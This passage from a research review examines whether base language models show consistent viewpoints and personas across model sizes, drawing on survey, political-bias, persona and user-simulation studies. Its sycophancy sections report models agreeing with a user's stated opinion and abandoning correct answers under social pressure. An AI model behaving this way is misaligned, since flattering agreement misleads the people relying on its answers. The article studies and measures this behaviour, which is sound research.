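The last row of the table shows why this result means less for small models. Averaging prevents the letter from determining which answer comes out ahead, but a strong letter preference still pushes the average towards 50/50. A small model could therefore have a real preference that barely shows in its adjusted response. A near-uniform response from a larger model with a weaker A-bias is better evidence that the content of the question had little influence. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 3-to-1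 preference in all three rows, provided the two effects multiply, as they do here.

A base model could do well on this test without a coherent persona. The prompts described nobody in particular, so a model that imitated a randomly chosen American each time would have reproduced the census frequencies. Base models of every size did not reproduce them, and their adjusted responses were far closer to uniform than to the answers of the whole country or any single state. Post-trained models' responses varied more between questions but were also closer to uniform. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its responses were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

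The result doesn't seem to depend on the prompt or the subject matter. The researchers tried eight other prompts on the open models, including an interview format and one that named the survey, and got much the same answers. They also got similar results with about 1,500 questions from a US opinion panel and about 2,300 from international surveys of attitudes and values.

These findings also cast doubt on earlier apparent evidence that base models share a default viewpoint. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models' opinions best matched those of Americans who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform in the surveys used, so a model that answered at random would also match them best.

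In a further experiment, the models filled in the whole census questionnaire one question at a time, with a summary of their earlier answers in the prompt. This comes closer to testing within-text coherence, since a model could now make its answers fit together. The researchers generated 100,000 questionnaires with each open model and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real census records, which it did correctly more than 90% of the time for every model. However, a classifier can succeed just because a model gives certain answers too often, so the result doesn't show how often the imaginary respondents contradicted themselves.

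### Consistency across related questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about base models. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from euthanasia and abortion to Thanksgiving, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then measured four kinds of consistency:

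- between paraphrases of one question
- between different questions on the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- between a multiple-choice answer and an open-ended one
- between translations of one question.

For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing the topic. They compared two such distributions, P and P′, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

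JS(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

M is the average of P and P′, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts the other. For a group of answers, the researchers found the central distribution with the smallest average divergence from them, and used the average distance from this centre as the inconsistency score. A score of 0 means all the distributions were identical. With two options, the highest possible score is about 0.46, which occurs when a model switches from certain support to certain opposition.

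On US topics in English, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an average topic inconsistency of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the post-trained version, which was therefore about 60% more inconsistent. The base model's score also varied much less between topics:

| | Lowest topic | Average | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
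| Human participants | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The post-trained model scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored roughly 0.1 and 0.2. The other base models, Llama 2 70B and Yi 34B, were also more consistent than their post-trained versions on topics and paraphrases. The paper contradicts itself about which version of Llama 3 did better on paraphrases.

The human figures probably overstate human inconsistency, because people had to pick a side on each question even when they were torn, while a model could express the same doubt as 50/50.

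These results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Moore and colleagues reported an order bias in the models they tested with fewer than 34 billion parameters, except Llama 3 8B, and excluded several small models that couldn't answer in the required format. They say they did not investigate whether their findings hold across scale. The order bias they saw in small models is consistent with the census study.

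### How undecided answers can look consistent

The inconsistency score depends on how far a model's probabilities move, not on whether its answer changes sides. The examples below calculate it for pairs of answers as the square root of the divergence, using natural logarithms, which reproduces the maximum of 0.46.

| Support/oppose on the first question | Support/oppose on the second | Does the answer change sides? | Inconsistency |
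|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | No side to change | 0 |
| 55/45 | 45/55 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | Yes | 0.14 |
| 95/5 | 60/40 | No | 0.16 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | Yes | 0.46 |

A model that moves from 95/5 to 60/40 gets a worse score than one that moves from 70/30 to 30/70, even though only the second changes sides. The base Llama 3 average of 0.12 is about what a model would get by switching between 67/33 and 33/67, but it could equally come from a model that stays on one side with modest changes in confidence.

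Moore and colleagues chose this measure to distinguish a model that is always undecided from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. Counting only the top answer would confuse the two. The distinction is sensible, but it means a model with no views at all gets a perfect score.

Choosing answers by letter can't explain the low scores. Moore and colleagues shuffled the answer order, so a model that chose by letter would have switched between support and opposition and scored close to the maximum. The base version of Llama 3 70B may have favored one side slightly but consistently on each question, or it may have stayed near 50/50 on everything. The second possibility would reconcile this study with the near-uniform answers in the census study, and it fits the base model's similar scores on every topic, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which possibility is correct.

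The best evidence comes from a closely related pair of base models. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 yes/no policy questions, then asked for that politician's answer to a further statement. They repeated this for seven statements and up to 192 politicians. They included the earlier answers in the prompt because models asked a single question often gave unstable answers. In one example with Llama 3.1 8B, the answer flipped from "no" to "yes" between two paraphrases of the same statement, and without instruction tuning the model predicted a token that was neither "yes" nor "no".

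With the 60 answers in the prompt, the probabilities of "yes" were as follows:

| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 44.4% | 38.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 50.4% | 41.0 points |

A model that was always certain, and said "yes" half the time, would have a standard deviation of 50 points. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a standard deviation of only 9, so most of its answers were close to 50/50, even with 60 clues about the person. It was much less decisive than the 8-billion-parameter base model. Such a drop in decisiveness would make the larger model look more consistent under the Jensen-Shannon measure, even if its views were no clearer.

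This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because Llama 3.1 is a later release than Llama 3 and the prompts were very different. The pattern also may not extend to other model families. The base version of OLMo 7B answered "no" to every statement, so its answers were consistent but gave no information about the politicians. It did not do this with a shorter prompt.

### Questions with opposite meanings

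Pairs of opposite questions can expose a model that always says "no", much like reverse-keyed items on a personality questionnaire. Someone who thinks colleges should accept international students would say "yes" when asked whether to allow this and "no" when asked whether to forbid it. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) included 40 such pairs in a larger set of altered questions from a US opinion panel. They sampled 50 answers to each question from the base versions of Llama 2 at three sizes, one of the few direct comparisons of base models by size.

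For each pair, they subtracted the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question from the share of "no" answers to the "allow" question. A respondent who treats the two as opposites scores 0. The scores were strongly negative at every model size. The table shows them with three other changes, all in percentage points and averaged over many questions.

| Change to the question | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
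|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" replaced by "forbid" | −60.4 | −55.1 | −42.2 |
| Order of the options reversed | 24.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
| Leading wording, such as "wouldn't you agree" | 1.9 | −11.9 | 7.3 |
| Typing errors, in a sample of the order questions | 1.7 | 11.6 | −1.1 |

The first row implies that the models said "yes" too often when asked opposite questions. Calculated from the scores, the average share of "yes" answers across the two wordings was 80% for the smallest model, 78% for the middle one and 71% for the largest, compared with 50% for a consistent respondent. "Yes" was always option A in these questions, so the test can't distinguish a habit of agreeing from a preference for the letter A.

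Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend with model size overall. Size helped most when the answer options were reordered: the 70-billion-parameter model shifted far less than the others. But the 13-billion model shifted more than the 7-billion one on this test and was also the most sensitive to typing errors. The figures average positive and negative shifts, so a small average doesn't prove that individual answers stayed the same.

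The researchers also checked whether a model's certainty predicted its stability. People who are sure of their opinions are less affected by the form of a question. The two smaller base models showed the opposite pattern when the researchers reversed the options. The answers that looked most certain changed the most, as one would expect if the certainty came from an option's letter or position. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the shift was −0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.78 for the 13-billion one, but only −0.12 for the 70-billion one. High confidence therefore does not prove that a viewpoint is stable, at least in small base models.

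The Swiss study contains a similar warning for larger ones. It includes four statements on which the politicians were almost evenly divided, so that always guessing the majority answer would be right only slightly more than half the time. The base models predicted the answers well on two of them and very badly on the other two:

| Subject of the statement | Always guessing the majority | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained |
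|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 52% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Environment | 52% | 81% | 77% | 89% |
| State security | 55% | 31% | 27% | 72% |
| Criminality | 51% | 22% | 24% | 84% |

Random guesses would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 24% means that the model usually predicted the opposite of what the politician said. The base models picked up something about each politician from the earlier answers but applied it in the wrong direction on half of these subjects, possibly because they continued the politician's general habit of saying "yes" or "no". If politicians on one side said "yes" more often in the first 60 answers, continuing that habit would give correct predictions for statements that side supports and wrong ones for statements it opposes. The larger base model was no better at avoiding the error.

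The 70-billion-parameter base model rarely moved far from 50/50, yet its slight preferences predicted views on redistribution 82% of the time, so low confidence does not imply a lack of information. Discarding every result close to 50/50 would have hidden this, while the reversed predictions would not have shown up if only steadiness had been measured. To show that a base model has a viewpoint, a study needs to report how strongly the model favours one side after correcting for order, and whether its preference reverses when the meaning of the question does.

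Moore and colleagues' topic scores partly meet the second requirement, because on some topics "yes" means support on one question and opposition on another. A model that always said "yes" would look inconsistent on euthanasia, where two of the five questions ask about possible abuses, but would score perfectly on women's rights, where "yes" means support on all four questions. The euthanasia questions also lower the score for a reasonable position, since a person can believe that legal euthanasia could be misused and still want it to be legal.

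### Political surveys

A more recent political study seems to reverse the result of Moore and colleagues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked base and post-trained models to answer 46 policy questions from a US election survey as if they were voters. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and measured inconsistency as the variance of the answers. This variance is 4c(1 − c), where c is the share of conservative answers, so it ranges from 0 for a model that always takes the same side to 1 for an even mix.

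| Model | Variance, base | Variance, post-trained | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 26% | 17% |

For comparison, the median American voter had a variance of 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61. By this measure, post-training made the models' views more coherent.

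The two studies' results differ largely because they measure weak preferences differently. Aldahoul and colleagues used each model's most common answer over ten runs, which turns a slight lean into a definite "support" or "oppose". A base model might lean 55/45 towards the liberal side on half the issues and 55/45 towards the conservative side on the rest. It would look very consistent under the Jensen-Shannon measure, because its probabilities barely change between questions, but would get the highest possible inconsistency score under the variance measure. Moore and colleagues also compared questions within one topic, while the election survey covers issues from guns to health care. Many real voters mix liberal and conservative opinions, so high variance doesn't rule out a believable character.

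These three base models were not answering at random, although coin flips would also give a variance close to 1. Their most common answers agreed more than 85% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of "support" and "oppose". A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever option came first on every question, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Mistral Nemo has 12 billion parameters, more than the Qwen model that passed this check, so size alone does not determine whether a base model chooses by position.

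Giving the same answers across orders doesn't necessarily show a consistent viewpoint. A model that answered "support" to every question, wherever the word appeared, would be perfectly consistent. It would also give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, because the survey includes both a ban on assault rifles and easier permits for carrying concealed guns. The even mixture from Qwen 2.5 7B could therefore reflect a habit of agreeing. This is less likely for Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were liberal about three-quarters of the time. Its clearer lean may not be due to its size, because the three models come from different families with different training data.

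*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models from three open families clustered around zero on a scale of political bias, and that instruction tuning moved them to the left. A score near zero could come from moderate views, strong views that cancel out, or answers close to uniform. Among the open instruction-tuned models, parameter count made little difference.

Other studies report clearer effects of size, but they include post-trained models, so they don't isolate the effect in base models. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek R1 on statements from a German voting-advice website, and found that larger models were consistently further left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and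 that their positions mostly varied less between languages. Aya Expanse 8B's answers, for example, were spread over several quadrants of the compass, while the 32B version's formed a tight cluster for nearly all languages. Aya Expanse is post-trained, however, so the larger version's greater stability may come from more effective tuning rather than size.

Order effects can also distort comparisons between model sizes, since they are often strongest in the smallest models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculated that a model always picking the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the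 social axis, which has more than twice as many weighted questions. When the researchers averaged over answer orders, the smallest model they tested scored exactly as a model that ignored the questions would. Without this averaging, a larger model could therefore seem more libertarian than a smaller one just because it picked the first option less often.

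## Do larger base models adopt the views and traits that a prompt suggests?

A survey question doesn't describe the person answering, so a base model has little information about whose views to express. Other tests put a character in the prompt. Some describe the speaker, while others introduce a user with a strong opinion and measure whether the reply agrees with the user.

Research teams at Anthropic and Google found that larger base models agree with the user more often. In a replication on OpenAI's base models, agreement was close to chance at every size. Nobody has fully explained the difference, although recent work suggests that the training text and the wording of the prompt matter more than size. The best-known test of whether a persona stays consistent across different kinds of task covers only post-trained models.

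### Tests written by a language model

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced model-written evaluations in 2022. To test for a trait, they had a language model write many statements, some that a person with the trait would endorse and some that such a person would reject. Researchers give the tested model one statement at a time, ask a question such as whether it would say this, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". The score is the share of statements for which the answer that fits the trait gets the higher probability. If the two kinds of statement are equally common, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

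The sycophancy items also offer two answers, but they begin with a short biography. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about Mark, a language-technology researcher from Seattle who enjoys hiking and playing the guitar. Mark rejects the claim that research on interpreting models is on the wrong track. The item ends with a question about nearly the same claim, with the options "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". Choosing B counts as sycophantic because it matches Mark's opinion. Three sets of these items cover research on language technology, philosophy and politics.

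Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, describe the main result from 2022, that agreement with the user rose with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), post-training that rewards the responses people prefer, did not reduce this agreement and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, add that the large models already agreed with users before any RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still cites the 2022 work as evidence that sycophancy tends to rise with scale.

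If larger base models adopt the views and traits that a prompt suggests, they have a strong default for how a conversation partner behaves. That would be surprising, because if base models are viewed as simulators of many authors, there is no obvious reason for one attitude to dominate as they grow.

### The replication on OpenAI's base models

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found the result startling because the prompt contains no information about the character who replies. A well-calibrated predictor should therefore not assign a probability near 1 to that character sharing the user's opinion. In 2023 nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models on the items about language-technology research, first with a prompt that ended in an opening bracket, and then with the original ending, "I believe the best answer is".

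| Base model | Agreement, first prompt | Agreement, original ending |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 53.7% (51.2–56.4) | 56.7% (56.0–57.5) |
| davinci-002 | 53.5% (51.3–55.8) | 52.6% (52.3–53.0) |

The brackets give confidence intervals. A commenter later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4 on 1,000 items, but did not say which ending the prompt had. All these figures are slightly above 50%, and agreement did not increase with model size. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly sided with the user, so the items can detect sycophancy.

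### Explanations for the conflict

One of the original authors suggested that the scoring might explain the difference. Perez and colleagues counted the items on which the user's answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist averaged the probability of the user's answer. The two scores can differ a lot, as the table of imaginary models shows. It assumes that the user's answer is option A on half the items.

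| Effect of the user's opinion | Effect of the letter A | Average probability of the user's answer | Items on which it is the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the odds by a fifth | None | 55% | 100% |
| Triples the odds | None | 75% | 100% |
| Triples the odds | Multiplies the odds by 50 | 52% | 50% |

A base model that leaned slightly towards the user on every item would look extremely sycophantic when scored by counting items, but neutral by the other method. When nostalgebraist recalculated the results by counting items, they barely changed. This rules out the scoring method as the cause and shows that the OpenAI models did not lean slightly towards the user on every item.

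The bottom row of the table is harder to rule out. A model that responds strongly to the biography can still score near 50% if it mostly chooses by letter. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) presented each of these philosophy items in both answer orders because Gemma 2 27B, a post-trained model, had a 93% bias towards option A. In base models, A-bias tends to weaken with size, so agreement could appear to rise with size even if the biography had the same effect on every model. The published figures from the dispute do not separate a weaker A-bias from a stronger response to the biography.

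The second possible explanation was the prompt's ending, which nostalgebraist tested on some of the models. Restoring the original wording raised agreement slightly for davinci and lowered it slightly for davinci-002, as the first table shows. These changes are far too small to make agreement rise steeply with model size.

Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models were really base models. Anthropic sometimes tuned a model to imitate a polite and helpful assistant before starting RLHF, which could have taught it to agree. One of the original authors denied that the models in the paper had received this tuning. That denial is the only evidence on the question, because the models were internal to the company.

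The last suggestion was that the models had been trained on different text. People mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so a base model's rate of agreement should depend on which kind it was trained on and which kind the prompt resembles. Nobody in the discussion tested this. A developer would have to train otherwise identical base models on different text and give them the same items.

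### Later results from other base models

Wei and colleagues gave all three sets of items to Google's PaLM models. In the base versions, agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. The 2022 result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models. Instruction tuning raised agreement by a similar amount, 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

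Yang and colleagues tested three recent, much smaller base models. The models answered in free text, and a second model judged which side each answer took. The table shows the share of answers that sided with the user.

| Base model | Language technology | Philosophy | Politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66.7% | 77.7% | 69.8% | 71.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.1% | 74.1% | 62.8% | 71.6% |
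| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9% | 75.9% | 66.6% | 72.1% |

These models agreed with the user far more often than davinci did, although davinci is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Size therefore can't be the main reason the studies differ. The method could be part of it, because Yang and colleagues discarded answers that took no clear side. However, they also measured answer probabilities on 300 of the items for a separate experiment. The average probability of the user's answer, the same statistic nostalgebraist first used, was 72%, 80% and 68% for the three base models. Unlike davinci, though, these models saw five worked examples before each item, which may have influenced their answers.

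Newer training text contains a larger share of assistant-style dialogue, which is a plausible cause. One hint comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five base models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. It counted how often adding a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, made a model switch from the correct answer to the cued one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar gap. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, however, switched about 5,580 times, more than its post-trained version. Qwen2.5's developers had used post-trained models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but could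 not test it.

Their comparison is limited because it counts the correct answers that each model dropped. A base model that answered fewer questions correctly in this format would have had fewer answers to drop.

### When agreement is just good prediction

Perez and colleagues attributed agreement in base models to the many conversations on the internet between people with similar views. A model that predicts text well should reproduce that pattern, whether or not it has anything like a wish to please.

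Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the unknown replier being an obliging assistant, who agrees with the user 95% of the time, and 0.6 to it being a random stranger, who agrees half the time. The model will then agree with the user with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. If it instead assigns probability 0.9 to the assistant, it will agree about 90% of the time. Agreement could therefore rise with scale because larger models identify the type of document more reliably, just as a better model of the two authors in the earlier example identifies the author faster.

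It isn't always clear whose answer the model is predicting, either. The item about Mark ends with "Answer:" and has no second speaker. A base model could reasonably treat it as a survey that Mark is filling in, in which case Mark's opinion is the correct continuation. A score of 72% would then show weak prompted coherence, because a faithful portrayal of Mark would score close to 100%. If a separate assistant is answering, the same score looks like sycophancy.

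Yao and colleagues found that labelling the speakers in a prompt changed whose suggested answer had more influence on the base version of OLMo 2 7B. In a plain prompt, a user's suggestion had more effect than a professor's, but the professor's had more effect when the speakers were labelled "User:" and "Assistant:".

The wording of the prompt may also explain why two studies disagree about how base models react when a user objects to their answer. Yao and colleagues had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could score mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning at most 20% in nearly every group of questions, while the post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. But Yang and colleagues found that base models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after 59% to 78% of objections. These objections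 named a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence. When the objection followed the model's first answer, the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:". In ordinary text those words usually introduce a different answer, so a base model that changed its answer may only have been continuing the text as it would normally go.

Wei and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the rise with size: larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. In that case, low agreement in a small model may reflect poor comprehension rather than independence. Rising agreement would then be evidence that larger base models make better use of a description in the prompt, but only modest evidence, because the biographies nearly state the answer. Matching Mark's declared view takes much less understanding than inferring what he thinks about childcare.

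### Does a suggestion have more effect on a larger base model?

Factual questions allow a more precise test, because researchers can measure how firmly a model held its answer before anyone suggested another. Yao and colleagues separate two quantities that a simple rate of agreement mixes together:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

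A model switches to the suggested answer only if the prompt's push toward it is larger than the lead of the model's original answer, with both measured in log-odds. With a lead of 3, the original answer is about 20 times as likely as the alternative. A push of 2 reduces this to 2.7 times, so the model still favors its original answer. The same push would reverse a lead of 1. On matters of opinion, base models often start near 50/50, so the lead is close to zero. From an even split, a push of only 1 would raise the probability of the user's answer to 73%.

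Researchers measured how strongly prompts shift the views or traits of base models from the Llama 3.1 family (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (7 billion to 72 billion).

| | Llama 3.1 base | Qwen2.5 base |
|---|---|---|
| Push from "I think the answer is …" | 2 to 4 at both sizes | 1.4 to 2.8 at every size |
| User's push minus a professor's, smallest model | 0.75 | 0.5 |
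| User's push minus a professor's, largest model | 0.13 | −0.5 |

The effect of a mistaken guess in the prompt did not shrink as the models grew. If opinions work the same way, agreement with views in the prompt should stay roughly level between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, which fits poorly with a steep rise. But the questions tested here have right answers, and a model may respond differently to a mistaken guess than to a political view.

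Larger base models gave more weight to the professor relative to the user, so they seem to make more use of who is speaking. But no base model, even at 72 billion parameters, consistently gave less weight to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" than to an ordinary stranger. Some of the larger post-trained models did. Much of the effect also came from mentioning an option at all, regardless of anyone's opinion. In the main experiments, on models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, a sentence that merely mentioned an option had at least half as much effect as the professor's endorsement of it.

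De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 56 base and post-trained models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They offered a true and a false answer, averaged the results over both answer orders, and then applied 13 kinds of social pressure. Among both base and post-trained models, larger ones preferred the truth more strongly. Pressure affected larger base models slightly more than smaller ones, but it affected larger post-trained models less. Prompts that described the user, from a child to a professor, without endorsing an answer changed less than 1% of answers.

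The two studies disagree about whether larger base models hold their answers more firmly. Yao and colleagues found that size added little, with typical leads between 2 and 5 for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. De Marez and colleagues did find a gain, which may be because they included much smaller models. Neither study found that suggestions move larger base models less. Holding facts more firmly would not help a model keep to a character's opinions on questions that have no right answer.

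### Does a persona carry from one task to another?

All these tests use a single format. A coherent persona should also be recognisable when the same character writes an essay, chats or fills in a form. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested this with five post-trained models, including three sizes of Llama. Each prompt assigned one kind of persona, defined by a mood (happy or sad), an occupation, a set of personality traits or a political position. The model then answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions, and held a short conversation. GPT-4o judged which traits the free-text responses expressed.

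Reusens and colleagues rated every persona on every trait, including traits that the prompt never mentioned. They measured consistency by the normalised entropy of these ratings, so a score of 0 means that a persona always came across the same way. The table shows how consistently each kind of persona came across as happy or sad.

| Persona set by the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
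|---|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Occupation | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Personality | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Political position | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The larger models were more consistent in the bottom three rows, where the prompt did not specify a mood. In the top row, where it did, the smallest model was already perfectly consistent, so the larger models could not improve on it. The gain from size is therefore closer to default coherence than to prompted coherence. Reusens and colleagues found that the models wrote in a cheerful tone unless the prompt or a stereotype suggested another, and the larger Llama models may do this more uniformly. A good simulator of human authors would not need this uniformity, since people with the same politics, such as socialists, can be happy or miserable.

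Qwen2.5 32B also filled in other unstated traits from stereotypes. Characters with an occupation came across as extroverts, except for the economist, and sad characters seemed less conscientious than happy ones. This might be reasonable prediction for a base model if the traits go together in real authors, but a distortion if they go together only in fiction and jokes.

Political personas were the hardest to maintain, scoring 0.40 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 in Qwen2.5 32B and 0.51 in Ministral 8B on their own political position. These scores are low partly because Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent. Someone with firm political views may never mention them when asked about music, but that silence would be scored as a contradiction. In the chat tasks, the traits set by the prompt were not significantly more consistent than the others.

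The study can't show how much of this comes from post-training, and Reusens and colleagues leave the comparison with base models to future work. The closest results for base models are from the personality questionnaires with short biographies and the test on Swiss politicians. Each used only one format, and neither showed a clear benefit from size.

There appears to be no published test that gives the yes/no trait statements, or one persona across several tasks, to base models that differ only in size. Such a test would need prompts that suit a text predictor. For example, the same short description of a character could introduce an interview, a signed essay and a forum post, and judges could check whether the three seem to come from one person. The designers would also have to decide how much to tell the model about the character.

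## Can a base model keep up one character through a long text or conversation?

Most of the tests so far asked a model for one short answer at a time. A long story or conversation is a fairer test of whether a base model can keep up one character, because base models learn to continue text. It is also the most direct test of coherence within a text.

Base models with 7 billion to 24 billion parameters are good at writing the next turn of a conversation as a person might have written it, and within one model family, larger models are slightly better. It is much less certain that they keep up the same character over many turns. Researchers who generate long life stories with base models of up to 70 billion parameters need a second model to catch contradictions. Nobody appears to have published a count of these contradictions for base models that differ only in size.

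### Predicting what a person writes next

In a 2026 study of persona mixtures, Kang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on five dialogue datasets. One came from Reddit, two (WildChat and LMSYS) contained people's chats with AI assistants, and two (MultiWOZ and DialOp) contained conversations in which someone books services or plans a trip. The researchers name seven pairs of models, but they leave Mistral 7B out of their result tables. Readers therefore can't compare sizes within the Mistral family, but they can within two Qwen families, each of which has a smaller and a larger model.

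Each base model received a real conversation followed by the next speaker's label and wrote eight possible replies. The post-trained models received the same conversation with an instruction to continue it as the user.

The first measure is how probable a model found the reply that the person really wrote:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here c is the conversation so far, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply and T is the number of tokens. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

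Applying the same formula to replies that the model generated itself gives an estimate of the model's own entropy, or how unpredictable its writing is. A model that had learned the human distribution exactly would get the same value for both kinds of reply. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a thesis that includes these experiments, gives the two values in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token:

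| Model | Reddit, human replies | Reddit, own replies | Trip planning, human replies | Trip planning, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.37 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 2.49 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 2.59 | 3.05 | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 4.45 | 1.19 | 4.97 | 1.51 |

The post-trained Qwen3 model assigned very high probability to its own replies and very low probability to human replies. The gap was much smaller for the base models, but on Reddit their own replies were less predictable than the human ones by almost half a nat per token. Random sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which the model then has to continue from. This may be one way a base model drifts off topic.

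Equal values are weak evidence on their own, because a model that gave every token the same probability would also score equally on both kinds of text. The score on human replies is more informative, and base models did better on it in all the pairs that Kang and colleagues reported.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found the opposite for Llama. On users' messages in WildChat, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98 in its base version and 26 in its post-trained version. Kang and colleagues got 4.3 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 for the post-trained one. Unlike Kang and colleagues, Naous and colleagues included opening messages, where no earlier conversation shows who is writing. In their tests, the 1-billion-parameter base model did better than the 8-billion one, with a perplexity of 38, so the format of the prompt may have mattered more than how well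 each model could imitate users.

### Matching a population of speakers

Kang and colleagues also compared the replies as a group, using a score called MAUVE. Software turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the human and model replies into clusters. P is the share of human replies in each cluster and Q is the share of model replies. MAUVE compares both with a blend of the two:

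R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

The divergence KL(P ‖ R) is large when the model misses kinds of reply that people write, and KL(Q ‖ R) is large when the model writes kinds that people rarely do. Converting each divergence to exp(−c × KL), where c is a scaling constant, gives two values that trace a curve as λ runs from 0 to 1. MAUVE is the area under this curve, and a score of 1 means that the two sets of replies are indistinguishable.

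On Reddit and the two chat collections, base models with more than 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97, while their post-trained versions scored 0.50 to 0.90. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on the chats, at 0.86 and 0.82. The next table shows the effect of size on the Qwen base models.

| Dialogue | Perplexity, Qwen2.5 7B → 14B | Perplexity, Qwen3 8B → 14B | MAUVE, Qwen2.5 7B → 14B | MAUVE, Qwen3 8B → 14B |
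|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 14.7 → 12.9 | 14.5 → 13.3 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| WildChat | 4.09 → 3.80 | 3.93 → 3.76 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
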